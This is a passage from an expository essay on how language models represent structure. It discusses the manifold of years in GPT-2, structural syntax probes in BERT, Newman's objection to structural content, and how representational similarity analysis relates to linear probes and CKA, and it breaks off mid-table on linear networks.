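*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values *Z* with a distance *d(z, z′)* between any two of them. For calendar years, the set is an interval and the distance is *|x − y|*. For dates, the set is a circle and the distance is the shorter way around it, *min(|x − y|, 365 − |x − y|)*, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart.

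They assume that the activation *Ψ(x)* for an input *x* is a sum of contributions from the features present in it:

*Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x)*.

Here *ρ_f(x)* measures how strongly feature *f* is present, and *v_f(x)* is a unit vector in a subspace belonging to that feature. In the simplest version, each feature has a single fixed direction. Modell and colleagues let the direction vary with the feature's value, so the contributions for 1919 and 1969 can point in different directions.

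The continuous correspondence hypothesis is that a continuous one-to-one map *φ* takes each value *z* to its direction *φ(z)*. If the set of values is compact (roughly, bounded and including its end points), the inverse of *φ* is also continuous, and *φ* is a homeomorphism. Such a map can bend and stretch the set but cannot tear it or glue parts together, so an interval becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop. The map preserves the order of years along the curve, apart from which end comes first, but need not preserve the distances between them, so the hypothesis is the counterpart of an ordinal scale.

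To say something about distance, Modell and colleagues add a second hypothesis. Whenever two values are close enough together,

*cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²)*.

The left side is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals their dot product because both have length one. The function *g* is smooth with *g′(0) < 0*, so similarity falls from 1 as two values begin to move apart. It falls at the same rate everywhere on the curve. The hypothesis does not restrict the similarity of distant values.

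From these two hypotheses they prove a theorem about paths. Let *η* be a path through the values, *γ* the corresponding path through the activations, and *L* the length of a path. Then

*L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) · L(η)*.

The map thus multiplies the length of every path by the same constant, so it takes shortest paths to shortest paths. It is a scaled isometry if we measure geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that stays on the curve.

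The proof uses the identity *½‖u − v‖² = 1 − u · v*, which holds for any two vectors *u* and *v* of length one. If they are the vectors for two nearby values at distance *d*, the right side is *1 − g(d²)*, which is approximately *−g′(0)d²* for small *d*. Hence *‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d*, so a short step in activation space is approximately a constant multiple of the step between the values. Adding up short steps along the whole path gives its approximate length. The error in each step shrinks at least as fast as *d²*, so doubling the number of steps cuts each error to about a quarter or less and their sum to about half or less. In the limit the error vanishes, and the length of the path in activation space is exactly *√(−2g′(0))* times the total of the steps between the values.

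We can check this with the 365 days of the year spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Dates *d* days apart have similarity *cos(2πd/365)*, which is close to *1 − ½(2π/365)²d²* for small *d*. The constant is therefore 2π/365, or about 0.017 per day, and the whole year has length 2π, the circle's circumference. Straight-line distance would not be proportional to time, because dates half a year apart are only 2 apart in a straight line, although the path between them along the circle has length π.

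In real models the curves also bend through further dimensions. Modell and colleagues suggest that this makes more functions of the value easy to compute. A layer works largely by taking dot products with the activation. If the years lay on a straight line, a dot product could only rise or fall steadily with the year. On a curve, it can be high for the 1940s and low before and after.

### The years, dates and colours

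Modell and colleagues took activations for the years 1900 to 1999 from layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2 model. Following a procedure by Engels and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part of each activation that concerns years, then scaled each vector to length one. To estimate distances along the curve, they linked every point to its ten nearest neighbours, the smallest number that left all the points connected, and measured the shortest route between points along these links.

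They first ranked the points by distance from the average point for 1900. The Spearman rank correlation with the true years was above 0.99, and the Kendall correlation was 0.97. Kendall's measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.97 means that 98.5% of pairs are in the right order if there are no ties.

Calendar distance did much worse. If the curve preserved it, the distance along the curve between two years would be proportional to the number of years between them. The plot showed no regular linear relation, and recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then tried a different distance,

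*d(x, y) = |log(2019 − x) − log(2019 − y)|*,

where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. Distances along the curve now rose in a straight line with this distance, with a correlation of 0.99.

The years 1919, 1969 and 1994 are 100, 50 and 25 years before 2019. On this scale, the distance from 1919 to 1969 is *log 100 − log 50 = log 2*, and the distance from 1969 to 1994 is also *log 50 − log 25 = log 2*, so a gap of 50 years equals a gap of 25. The midpoint of the century is about 1970, and the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

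The positions on the curve behave like an interval scale, since the theorem leaves the unit open and the starting point is arbitrary. For the years' ages, counted back from 2019, the curve preserves the fact that 100 is to 50 as 50 is to 25, but not the fact that each ratio is two. This is because changing the unit of the logarithms amounts to raising every age to some power.

Modell and colleagues ran the same tests on dates and colours. They used vectors from an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, and kept only the first few principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most.

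| Variable | Distance between values | When they chose it | Fit of distances along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, GPT-2 | Calendar years | Before the test | No regular linear relation |
| Years, GPT-2 | Difference in *log(2019 − year)* | After calendar years failed | Correlation 0.99 |
| Dates, embedding model | Shorter way round the year | Before the test | Correlation 0.97 |
| Colours, embedding model | Shorter way round the colour wheel | Before the test | "Weakly plausible" |

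For dates, similarity stopped following distance once two dates were far apart, which the second hypothesis permits.

### How much the fit establishes

The logarithmic distance has the highest correlation, but its test was the easiest to pass. Once the years lie in order on a curve, *some* distance on years is bound to fit. If *s(x)* is the length of the curve from 1900 to the year *x*, and the distance between two years is defined as *|s(x) − s(y)|*, then the map from years to the curve is an isometry by definition. So saying that GPT-2 preserves "a distance" between years adds nothing to saying that it preserves their order. This is not true of surfaces, because no choice of distance along each of a sphere's two axes will flatten it. The logarithmic result is informative only because the formula is simple and has few numbers to adjust. In this respect, the result for dates is better evidence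 despite its slightly lower correlation, because the yearly cycle was the obvious distance to try.

A correlation of 0.99 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because calendar distance and logarithmic distance correlate with each other at about 0.93 across all pairs of years from 1900 to 1999. If we replace 2019 with 2030 in the formula, the new distances correlate with the old ones at more than 0.99. The bend in the plot is good evidence against calendar distance, but the fit is little evidence that 2019 is the right reference year.

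Independent evidence supports the general shape. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve language models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524, about a million pairs for each model. They compared the ratings with three distances: the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, the number of edits needed to turn one string of digits into the other, and a logarithmic distance measured from the year 2025. The third distance predicted the ratings best in most models. For two past years, its formula is the one for GPT-2 with 2025 in place of 2019. When the prompt called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", the plain logarithm predicted the ratings best in most models.

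That contrast shows that the compression towards the distant past does not come from the digits alone. Like Modell and colleagues, Li and colleagues fixed the reference year instead of fitting it. When they looked for the point where neighbouring years seemed least similar, they found 2010 for one large Llama model and 2024 for GPT-4o. Their evidence favours a scale that compresses years far from the present, but does not establish which year counts as the present. They also found a similar pattern in embedding models and trace it partly to training text.

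Testing whether a model preserves distance as well as order requires a well-chosen set of values. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied how seven language models encode the time until an event, using ten phrases from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". They averaged the activations for each phrase and projected the averages onto the direction of a probe that distinguishes short times from long ones. Position along this direction rose with the logarithm of the number of days, and the fit explained 90.5% to 95.4% of the variance, depending on the model. Gupta and Shenk conclude that the models encode the magnitude of the time, not just its rank.

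The comparison with rank does not fully support that conclusion. On the Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing fits that penalises extra parameters, the logarithm beat rank by 2.6 to 4.8 points, below the paper's own threshold of 6 for decisive evidence. The margin was so small because each duration in the phrases is very roughly a constant multiple of the one before, so the logarithms of the ten durations correlate with their ranks at 0.995. A set with several durations close together and a few far apart would have been a better test.

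Gupta and Shenk also measured how well distances along a fitted curve matched distances between the times. For times that the text stated outright, the average correlation ranged from 0.18 in one model to 0.81 in another. Times can therefore form a regular scale along a single direction even when the curve as a whole does not preserve the distances between them.

Processing also matters in GPT-2, where the curve of years consists of vectors reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder, and the activations themselves contain much else. For the embedding model, Modell and colleagues found that a simple distance usually fitted only after they had discarded most of the principal components. They doubt that the discarded part was noise, since it often showed clear structure, and suspect that similarity in the model is richer than any distance they tried. The neighbour graph can also introduce errors,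 because one false link between two distant stretches of the curve makes every route that uses it too short. They report that researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure, because we are free to define the relations between its members. The same problem arises for activations. If we label a hundred random vectors 1900 to 1999 in any order, and call one vector "later" than another whenever its label is later, the vectors preserve the order of the years perfectly.

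Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites Newman among the sources of this worry. He argues that structural correspondences are so common that a theory relying on them alone would count any structure as a representation and leave its content radically indeterminate.

This form of the objection does not defeat the result for GPT-2. The network produces the vector for 1969 when given "1969", so researchers did not choose that pairing. The angles between the vectors are the same whatever the labels are, so researchers did not invent that relation either. If someone shuffled the labels, the rank correlation would fall to about zero. Two defenders of structural knowledge make a similar point more generally. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, replies that Newman never showed that claims about structure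 are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that *some* relations with a given structure exist, which tells us little more than how many things there are. On the second, our knowledge singles out a particular structure, which is far from trivial but still does not identify the things that have it.

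Some of the objection still applies to the years. Researchers fixed the relation among the vectors but remained free to choose the distance between years, and for a curve some choice will always succeed. They can reduce this freedom by choosing the distance in advance or by taking it from a different source, such as the model's behaviour. For weekdays and months in a Llama model, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares distances along the activation curve with distances between the model's output probabilities and finds a strong correlation.

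Even a distance chosen in advance does not settle what the activations represent, as Lutz's second reading suggests, because the same curve would fit any other variable whose values were spaced in the same way. Williams describes the general problem that a state may correspond to one structure only because that structure resembles another, which better explains what the model does. The curve in GPT-2 might reflect how long ago a year was or how richly texts describe it, and these two variables are correlated.

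### Order, distance and use

Many explanations of a model's behaviour require only preserved order. To continue "The exhibition ran from 1932 to 19" sensibly, a model has to prefer later years to earlier ones, and it could still do so however the curve were stretched. A claim that the model treats 1919 and 1969 as being as far apart as 1969 and 1994 requires preserved distance. So does an explanation of why it confuses 1903 with 1908 more often than 1993 with 1998, if it does. Evidence that the years appear in the right order is not enough to support either one.

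Neither preserved order nor preserved distance shows that the model uses the curve. The theorem relates years to activations but does not cover later layers. Modell and colleagues did not intervene on the activations for years, or test whether the few misplaced years correspond to mistakes in GPT-2's output, as the error condition would require.

Most philosophers who tie content to structure already require more than a correspondence. Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that structural representations form a distinctive kind because a system uses or exploits the correspondence. Williams reports broad agreement that the correspondence must explain success at some task, and that success must depend on how close the correspondence is. The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring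 places tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain exploits this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal, so a distorted pattern would produce worse routes.

For language models, Mallory looks for an operation that acts on the relation itself. Distances between activations represent something only if the network computes with them. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, take dot products between vectors, so GPT-2 could use distance, but this does not show that it does. A head first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, so the distances it works with may differ from those a researcher measures on the curve.

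Researchers could use the example of equal gaps to test whether later layers use the logarithmic distance or only the order. They would move the activation from the point for 1919 to the point for 1969, then from 1969 to 1994, and measure how far the model's predictions shift each time. On tasks that depend on the time between events, the two shifts should be about equal if later layers use the distance, but need not be if they use only the order.

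Gupta and Shenk's interventions show why such a test is necessary. They ranked attention heads by how well a probe could read the time from each head's output, and separately by how much the model's output changed when they replaced that head's activation. For times stated outright, the top ten heads on the two lists shared no heads in six of the seven models and only one in the seventh. When they swapped the position along the direction from short to long times, the output changed in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where they could not rule out a fault in the experiment. But they swapped only between short and long times, so the result cannot show whether equal steps along that direction have equal effects.

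## Sentence trees in BERT: distances found by a fitted probe

Years of the twentieth century lie on a line, so any two have one obvious distance between them, but two words in a sentence have both a distance in the text and a distance in the grammar. In "Yesterday Ann laughed loudly", "Yesterday" and "Ann" are neighbours, yet neither depends grammatically on the other. Both depend on "laughed", and so does "loudly". A dependency parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Here "laughed" is one link from each of the other three words, which are two links from one another.

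As *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out, a full list of these distances determines the tree, apart from the direction of its links. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, found that BERT's activations come close to preserving the distances, but only after a linear transformation fitted to the trees. It is therefore unclear how much of the structure comes from BERT and how much from the transformation.

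### The structural probe

The structural probe is a single matrix *B*. It predicts the tree distance between words *i* and *j* from their activations *a_i* and *a_j* as

*‖B(a_i − a_j)‖²*.

In other words, it subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by *B*, and adds up the squares of the numbers that come out. Training adjusts *B* to minimise

*Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(a_i − a_j)‖² |*,

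where *s* runs over the training sentences, *n_s* is the number of words in a sentence, and *d_T* is the tree distance. Dividing by *n_s²*, the number of word pairs, stops long sentences from dominating. The same *B* has to work for every sentence.

Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on the Penn Treebank. For each test sentence, they built the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance, and measured the share of true links it contained. For the sentence about Ann, linking each word to the next would recover two of the three true links.

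| Activations given to the probe | True links recovered | Rank correlation with tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| Context-free vectors averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Context-free vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
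| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The baselines serve the same purpose here as control tasks do for word classes. The first baseline shows that the probe cannot work out a tree from the words alone. The trees from the untrained layer mostly differ only slightly from trees that link neighbouring words, and BERT-large scores 23 percentage points higher than that layer.

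### Why the distances are squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not settle why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave an explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, and the four-word sentence is enough to illustrate it.

Plain distance can reproduce tree distance exactly only when the tree is a chain without branches, however many dimensions the space has. In this tree, "Yesterday", "Ann" and "loudly" are each 1 away from "laughed" and 2 away from each other. For plain distance to match, "Yesterday" and "Ann" must lie on a straight line with "laughed" in the middle. The same reasoning puts "loudly" directly opposite "Yesterday", so "loudly" and "Ann" would occupy the same point when they should be 2 apart.

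Using squared distance avoids this problem. For example, "laughed" can be at (0, 0, 0), "Yesterday" at (1, 0, 0), "Ann" at (0, 1, 0) and "loudly" at (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from "laughed" to each of the other words is then 1, and the squared distance between any two of those other words is 1² + 1² = 2, as required.

Any tree can be embedded so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Each link gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and each word lies one unit along that direction from the word it depends on. A tree of *n* words therefore needs *n* − 1 dimensions. A path of *m* links consists of *m* perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras its ends are at squared distance *m*. Plain distance in the transformed space thus grows with the square root of tree distance, and the map is not an isometry for tree distance itself.

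Coenen and colleagues add that the directions need not be chosen in advance. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a network could approximate the construction by adding a random step for each link, without any plan of the whole tree. In 64 dimensions, two words two links apart would typically be at a squared distance between 1.75 and 2.25. The 64-dimensional case is relevant because Hewitt and Manning found that a *B* with more than 64 or 128 rows recovered no more links, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024 dimensions.

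The transformed BERT space preserves tree distance only approximately. Every link in the tree should have a squared length of 1, but Coenen and colleagues found averages from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

### Fitted distances and raw distances

For the years in GPT-2, researchers measured distances between activations and then looked for a matching distance between years. Hewitt and Manning instead took the distances between words from linguists' trees and adjusted the measure of distance between activations to match them. Newman's objection also applies to this freedom to adjust the measure.

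The twenty activation vectors for a twenty-word sentence, in a space of 1,024 dimensions, are almost certainly linearly independent, so for any twenty points we choose, some matrix sends the vectors to them. This means that some *B* exactly reproduces any tree we choose for that sentence, including one that no linguist would accept. The existence of a suitable *B* for a single sentence is therefore not evidence about BERT. All the evidence comes from one *B* working for thousands of sentences, including sentences it was not fitted to, and working much less well on the baselines.

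A distance measured in the raw space has no adjustable parameters, so fitting could not produce a match with the trees. But claiming that raw distances match the trees is also a much stronger claim, because grammar would have to account for most of the differences between activations, and there is little reason to expect that. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) notes that raw distances are not directly comparable with tree distances because a model does not encode syntax in isolation. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025), raw distances in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large recovered links far less accurately than fitted distances. The two performed about equally only in special cases, such as links very deep in the tree.

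Raw distance is not neutral either, because it weights every neuron equally. Rescaling one neuron changes the raw distances even if later weights compensate for it. A fitted *B* could also compensate for the rescaling, so the probe's best score would stay the same.

A match in the raw space would show that words close in the tree have similar activations overall, whereas a match after fitting shows only that some linear map, shared by all sentences, produces distances that match those in the tree. The match after fitting is good evidence for the information condition, and for the structure condition if we allow the relation among activations to be one that a researcher had to find. It is not evidence that BERT's later layers apply the same map.

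### Grammar, meaning and position

The fitted distance may also track something that only correlates with grammar. "Dog" and "barked" are often linked in a tree, and a probe could learn to place them close together because of their meanings. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by training probes on ordinary English, then replacing many words in the test sentences with invented ones that had the right grammatical endings. The trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied on grammar alone should have done equally well.

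On ordinary sentences, the structural probe's rank correlation for BERT was 0.078 above a baseline that always guesses the most common tree for a sentence of that length. On nonsense sentences containing invented words, the lead shrank to 0.037, and GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next. A second probe, trained to predict the links between words rather than their distances, did worse on nonsense by an average of 15.4 percentage points across three models. With that probe, BERT still beat the best baseline on nonsense by 20.4 points, so meaning cannot fully explain the probe's success. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because the probes may be at fault, having been trained only on meaningful sentences. The invented words were also new to BERT, which could have disturbed its activations.

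Position in the sentence is a harder confound to eliminate. Diego-Simón and colleagues generated sentences that varied one factor at a time. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", puts more words between "mouse" and "moves" without changing the link between them. A gap of three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link the verb to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. The predictability of the words made little difference.

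Linking neighbouring words recovers under half of the links in the Penn Treebank, so word order does not fully explain the probe's results. But the network must have learned from ordered text for the probe to work. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, probed a model that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words shuffled. The probe recovered 9.3% of links, against 81.5% for BERT-base. A random tree would score about 9.3% on a 21-word sentence, so knowing which words tend to occur together is not enough to recover the trees.

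There is also evidence that grammar and meaning occupy different directions. Coenen and colleagues fitted a second matrix to word senses and found it nearly perpendicular to the structural probe. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing syntactic averages from the activations for whole sentences made it much harder for a probe to identify a sentence's sequence of word classes, but raised the success rate at matching sentences to their paraphrases by roughly 5%. Removing shuffled averages had almost no effect. However, a sequence of word classes is not a tree, and neither measurement tests whether the network uses the information.

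### Changing the tree inside BERT

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested whether BERT uses the syntactic information that a probe finds in its activations. They chose sentences with two possible trees. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank could be "were", if she saw them both, or "was", if "the dog" begins a new clause. They adjusted BERT's activations at one layer in small steps until a probe's output matched one of the two trees. Then they ran the remaining layers and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

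When the researchers used probes for tree distance to edit BERT's activations, its predictions moved in the direction that the chosen tree implied. With the strongest probe, edits toward the plural tree at any layer from 4 to 21 made plural verbs more likely than edits toward the singular tree did. These edits could have worked by marking the subject as plural without changing the tree, but a second set of sentences makes that less likely. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", a word like "she" fits one tree and a word like "suddenly" fits the other, and BERT's predictions again followed the chosen tree. Harding's test for use requires this pattern of change.

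In the same experiment, edits made through a probe for depth (the number of links between a word and the root of the tree) had little effect. Edits made through the probes also did not consistently change the answers of a BERT model further trained to answer questions, whichever probe was used.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, traced these failures to redundancy. They estimated that the first half of BERT's activation vector carries 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6, and the whole only 2.7. So, as with word class, a probe may find a copy that later layers do not use. They hid a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step, which forces it to use every copy. Edits through the new depth probes changed BERT's predictions, and some models with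 further training now responded too.

These experiments are the best evidence that BERT uses information about trees, but they are weaker evidence that it uses the geometry, meaning the squared distance that a single matrix defines. The largest effects in 2021 came from a probe with three layers, and all the probes in 2022 were non-linear, so the edits did not isolate that distance. An attention head could in principle compute part of it, because expanding the formula gives a term *−2 a_i · (BᵀB a_j)*, which has the same form as the dot products that heads take. To show that BERT works this way, someone would have to find heads whose matrices resemble *BᵀB* and change what they do.

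### Newer models

The basic finding has held up in models other than BERT. Vigneaux and colleagues fitted structural probes to five models and recovered between 76.2% and 81.5% of the links in sentence trees. BERT-base scored highest, ahead of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and ModernBERT, a 2025 redesign of BERT.

They also scored each grammatical relation separately. Set phrases and auxiliary verbs scored well, while links between a main clause and an adverbial clause scored badly. Three properties explained 74% of the variation among relations in BERT-base: how far apart the linked words usually are, how much that distance varies, and how much the head words (the ones other words depend on) differ in meaning. If the typical distance doubles and the other two stay the same, the expected score falls by about 17 percentage points. The fitted distances are also less accurate for relations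 with more varied vocabulary, although an abstract encoding of "object of a verb" should not depend on which verb it is. This fits the results with nonsense sentences.

Distance alone also leaves out what kind of link joins two words and which word depends on the other. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduces a probe that uses both the direction and the length of the difference between two transformed activations. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that its accuracy fell more slowly as the words got farther apart. But direction and length do not combine perfectly, because if every link of one type pointed in exactly the same direction, two such links in a row would give a squared distance of 4, while the tree distance is 2.

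It is more doubtful whether these distances help to explain behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how often each model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. A model's structural-probe score explained about 5% of the variation in this accuracy, which is not statistically significant. The correlation was significant for one of thirteen grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself". But a control probe trained on the similarity of word meanings could also correlate strongly with results on a grammatical task, so a single such correlation is poor evidence.

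A comparison across models cannot show that a particular model makes no use of its trees. The same study also made a more direct comparison on single sentences, checking whether the probe found the relevant link, such as the one from subject to verb, when the model ranked the correct sentence higher. The two outcomes agreed only 40% to 60% of the time. Many of the errors therefore probably come from the probe rather than the model, and the error condition remains unmet. For example, if the probe links "moves" to "cat" but the model still treats "mouse" as the subject, the model has not misrepresented anything.

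Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that models use the encoding their probes detect. The interventions on BERT make it likely that its later layers use some of the same information. For the newer models in these studies, the evidence supports only the claim that a linear map can recover most of a sentence's tree. These newer models are all far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

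## Networks with the same function: what representational similarity analysis compares

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances among one system's activations with the distances among those of a second system, such as another network or a brain. It uses these distances as they are, whereas for the sentence trees, researchers fitted them to distances that linguists had supplied. Researchers often treat a close match as evidence that the two systems represent the same things. But two networks can produce the same output for every input even though the distances among their activations differ, and networks with similar distances can compute different functions.

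### The steps of RSA

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini gave the method its name in 2008. They wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models, and nobody knew which neuron should correspond to which unit of a model. RSA avoids that question because it compares only relations within each system. It has four steps:

1. Choose *n* inputs and present the same ones to systems *A* and *B*.
2. Record the response to each input *i*, a vector *a_i* in *A* and *b_i* in *B*. The two vectors can have different lengths.
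3. Within each system, compute the distance between every pair of responses, for example *D^A_ij = ‖a_i − a_j‖* and *D^B_ij = ‖b_i − b_j‖*.
4. Correlate the two lists of distances: *RSA(A, B) = corr(D^A_ij, D^B_ij)*, taken over all pairs with *i < j*.

Thirty images give 435 distances per system. Some researchers use cosine similarity instead of straight-line distance in the third step, and many use a rank correlation in the last, so that only the order of the distances counts. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that the distance matrix shows which distinctions between stimuli a system emphasises and which it plays down. An early application, described in *Representational maps in the brain*, compared brain scans of people with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Both species saw images of animate and inanimate objects,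 and researchers did not have to match individual monkey neurons to locations in the human brain.

The second matrix can also hold distances between values of a variable, such as the number of years between two dates. RSA then tests a weaker form of the structure condition than isometry, because a correlation does not require the distances to be exactly proportional.

### Second-order isomorphism

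The idea behind RSA comes from psychology. In 1970 Shepard and Chipman argued that the mental representation of a square should be more closely related to that of a rectangle than to that of a taste, though it need not be square. They called this a second-order isomorphism, in which relations among the representations match relations among the objects, even if no single representation resembles its object. In their experiment, people judged how similar pairs of American states were in shape, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines, and the two sets of judgements agreed closely.

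In 2000, Laakso and Cottrell proposed that two networks share content to the extent that the distances among their hidden states agree. The philosopher Paul Churchland had suggested that the content of a network's state is its position in activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two networks with different numbers of units have different spaces, so nobody can say whether their states have the same position. Laakso and Cottrell replied that distances are comparable even when positions are not. They trained networks to name colours, varying the input encoding and the number of hidden units, and found that the distances among hidden states correlated strongly across networks.

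### Stretching one axis

A small example shows the difficulty with this view. Suppose a layer with two units gives the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) for inputs P, Q and R, and the next layer computes *y = 3a₁ + a₂*. The outputs are 0, 3 and 2. Now multiply the first unit's activation by ten and divide the weight that reads it by ten, so that *y = 0.3a₁ + a₂*. The outputs are still 0, 3 and 2, but the distances have changed:

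| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 10 |
| P and R | 2 | 2 |
| Q and R | 2.24 | 10.20 |

P's nearest neighbour was Q and is now R. The two networks behave identically, but the rank correlation between their lists of distances is only 0.5, and the ordinary correlation is −0.32. The change does not affect which variables a linear probe can read. If a probe *w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b* read some variable before the change, replacing *w₁* with *w₁/10* lets it read that variable equally well afterwards.

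If the next layer multiplies the activation *a* by a matrix *W*, replacing *a* with *Da* and *W* with *WD⁻¹* leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix *D* (Cain, 2026, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*). Cain made such changes to a small image classifier. When *D* stretched activations twenty times as much in one direction as in another, about 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, but every prediction stayed the same.

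The distances between activations are still facts about a particular network, but they can't by themselves explain its output, because the network would have given the same output with different distances.

### Probes and RSA compared

Probing and RSA differ in which changes to the activations affect their results. The table applies to RSA that uses straight-line distances and compares them by correlation.

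| Change to the activations | Best linear probe | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the same vector to all of them | No effect | No effect |
| Rotation or reflection | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplying all of them by one positive number | No effect | No effect |
| Stretching one axis, or any other invertible linear map | No effect | Can change the result |

The difference between probes and RSA shrinks if the probe is penalized for large weights. Reading a variable takes a larger weight on a compressed axis than on a stretched one, so stretching an axis can change what the probe reads, just as it can change an RSA score.

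Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, turn this into an exact result for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA. CKA compares dot products instead of distances, after subtracting the mean activation. Let the rows of a matrix *X* be one network's activations for *M* inputs, and let *z* be a list of target values, one per input. The linear readout *w* that best matches the targets, with a penalty on the size of its weights, is proportional to *Xᵀz*. Its prediction for input *i* is therefore proportional to

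*Σ_j (x_i · x_j) z_j*.

The prediction for input *i* is a sum of all the targets, with the target for each input *j* weighted by the dot product of *j* and *i*. The matrix of dot products, *K_X = XXᵀ*, therefore determines the readout for every possible set of targets.

For a second network with activations *Y*, the agreement between the two readouts is the dot product of their predictions, *(K_X z) · (K_Y z)*. If we average this over random targets that are uncorrelated and have variance one, the result is *Tr(K_X K_Y)*, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices gives a score between 0 and 1,

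*CKA(X, Y) = Tr(K_X K_Y) / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖)*.

So CKA measures how closely two networks' best readouts agree, averaged over all possible decoding tasks. Penalising the variance of the predictions instead of the size of the weights gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which doesn't change under any invertible linear map of either network's activations. In the example with P, Q and R, CKA is 0.49 and CCA is 1. The CCA score is uninformative here because with only three inputs it would be 1 for any two triangles.

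Harvey and colleagues also studied Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. After suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts agree on average. But the readouts can also agree on average when the distance is large, if the differences between the networks are spread over many dimensions.

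These results give similarity scores a meaning in terms of information, but nearly all of the tasks in the average are arbitrary assignments of numbers to inputs, so two networks could have a high score and still differ on the one variable a researcher cares about. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compare systems on a chosen task instead. For two image categories, they find the direction in each system that best separates the categories, then correlate the images' positions along the two directions. The correlation was about 0.57 between two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between 43 image classifiers and the monkeys. The more accurate classifiers matched the monkeys less well. This measure ignores variation that is irrelevant to the task, but it assumes that each system reads its own activations in the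 best linear way, and whether a system does so is a separate question.

### Linear networks with the same function

The stretched network was an artificial copy, so it doesn't show whether training could produce networks that differ in this way. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines this question in two-layer linear networks, which compute *y = W₂W₁x* and have hidden activations *h = W₁x*. The hidden layer adds nothing to what such a network can compute, but the mathematics is simple enough for the paper to describe every solution with the lowest possible training error. It groups these solutions by what else they minimise. In the table, *‖·‖²* is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the similarity matrix contains the dot products of the hidden activations for the training inputs *X*.

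| Type of solution | What else it minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
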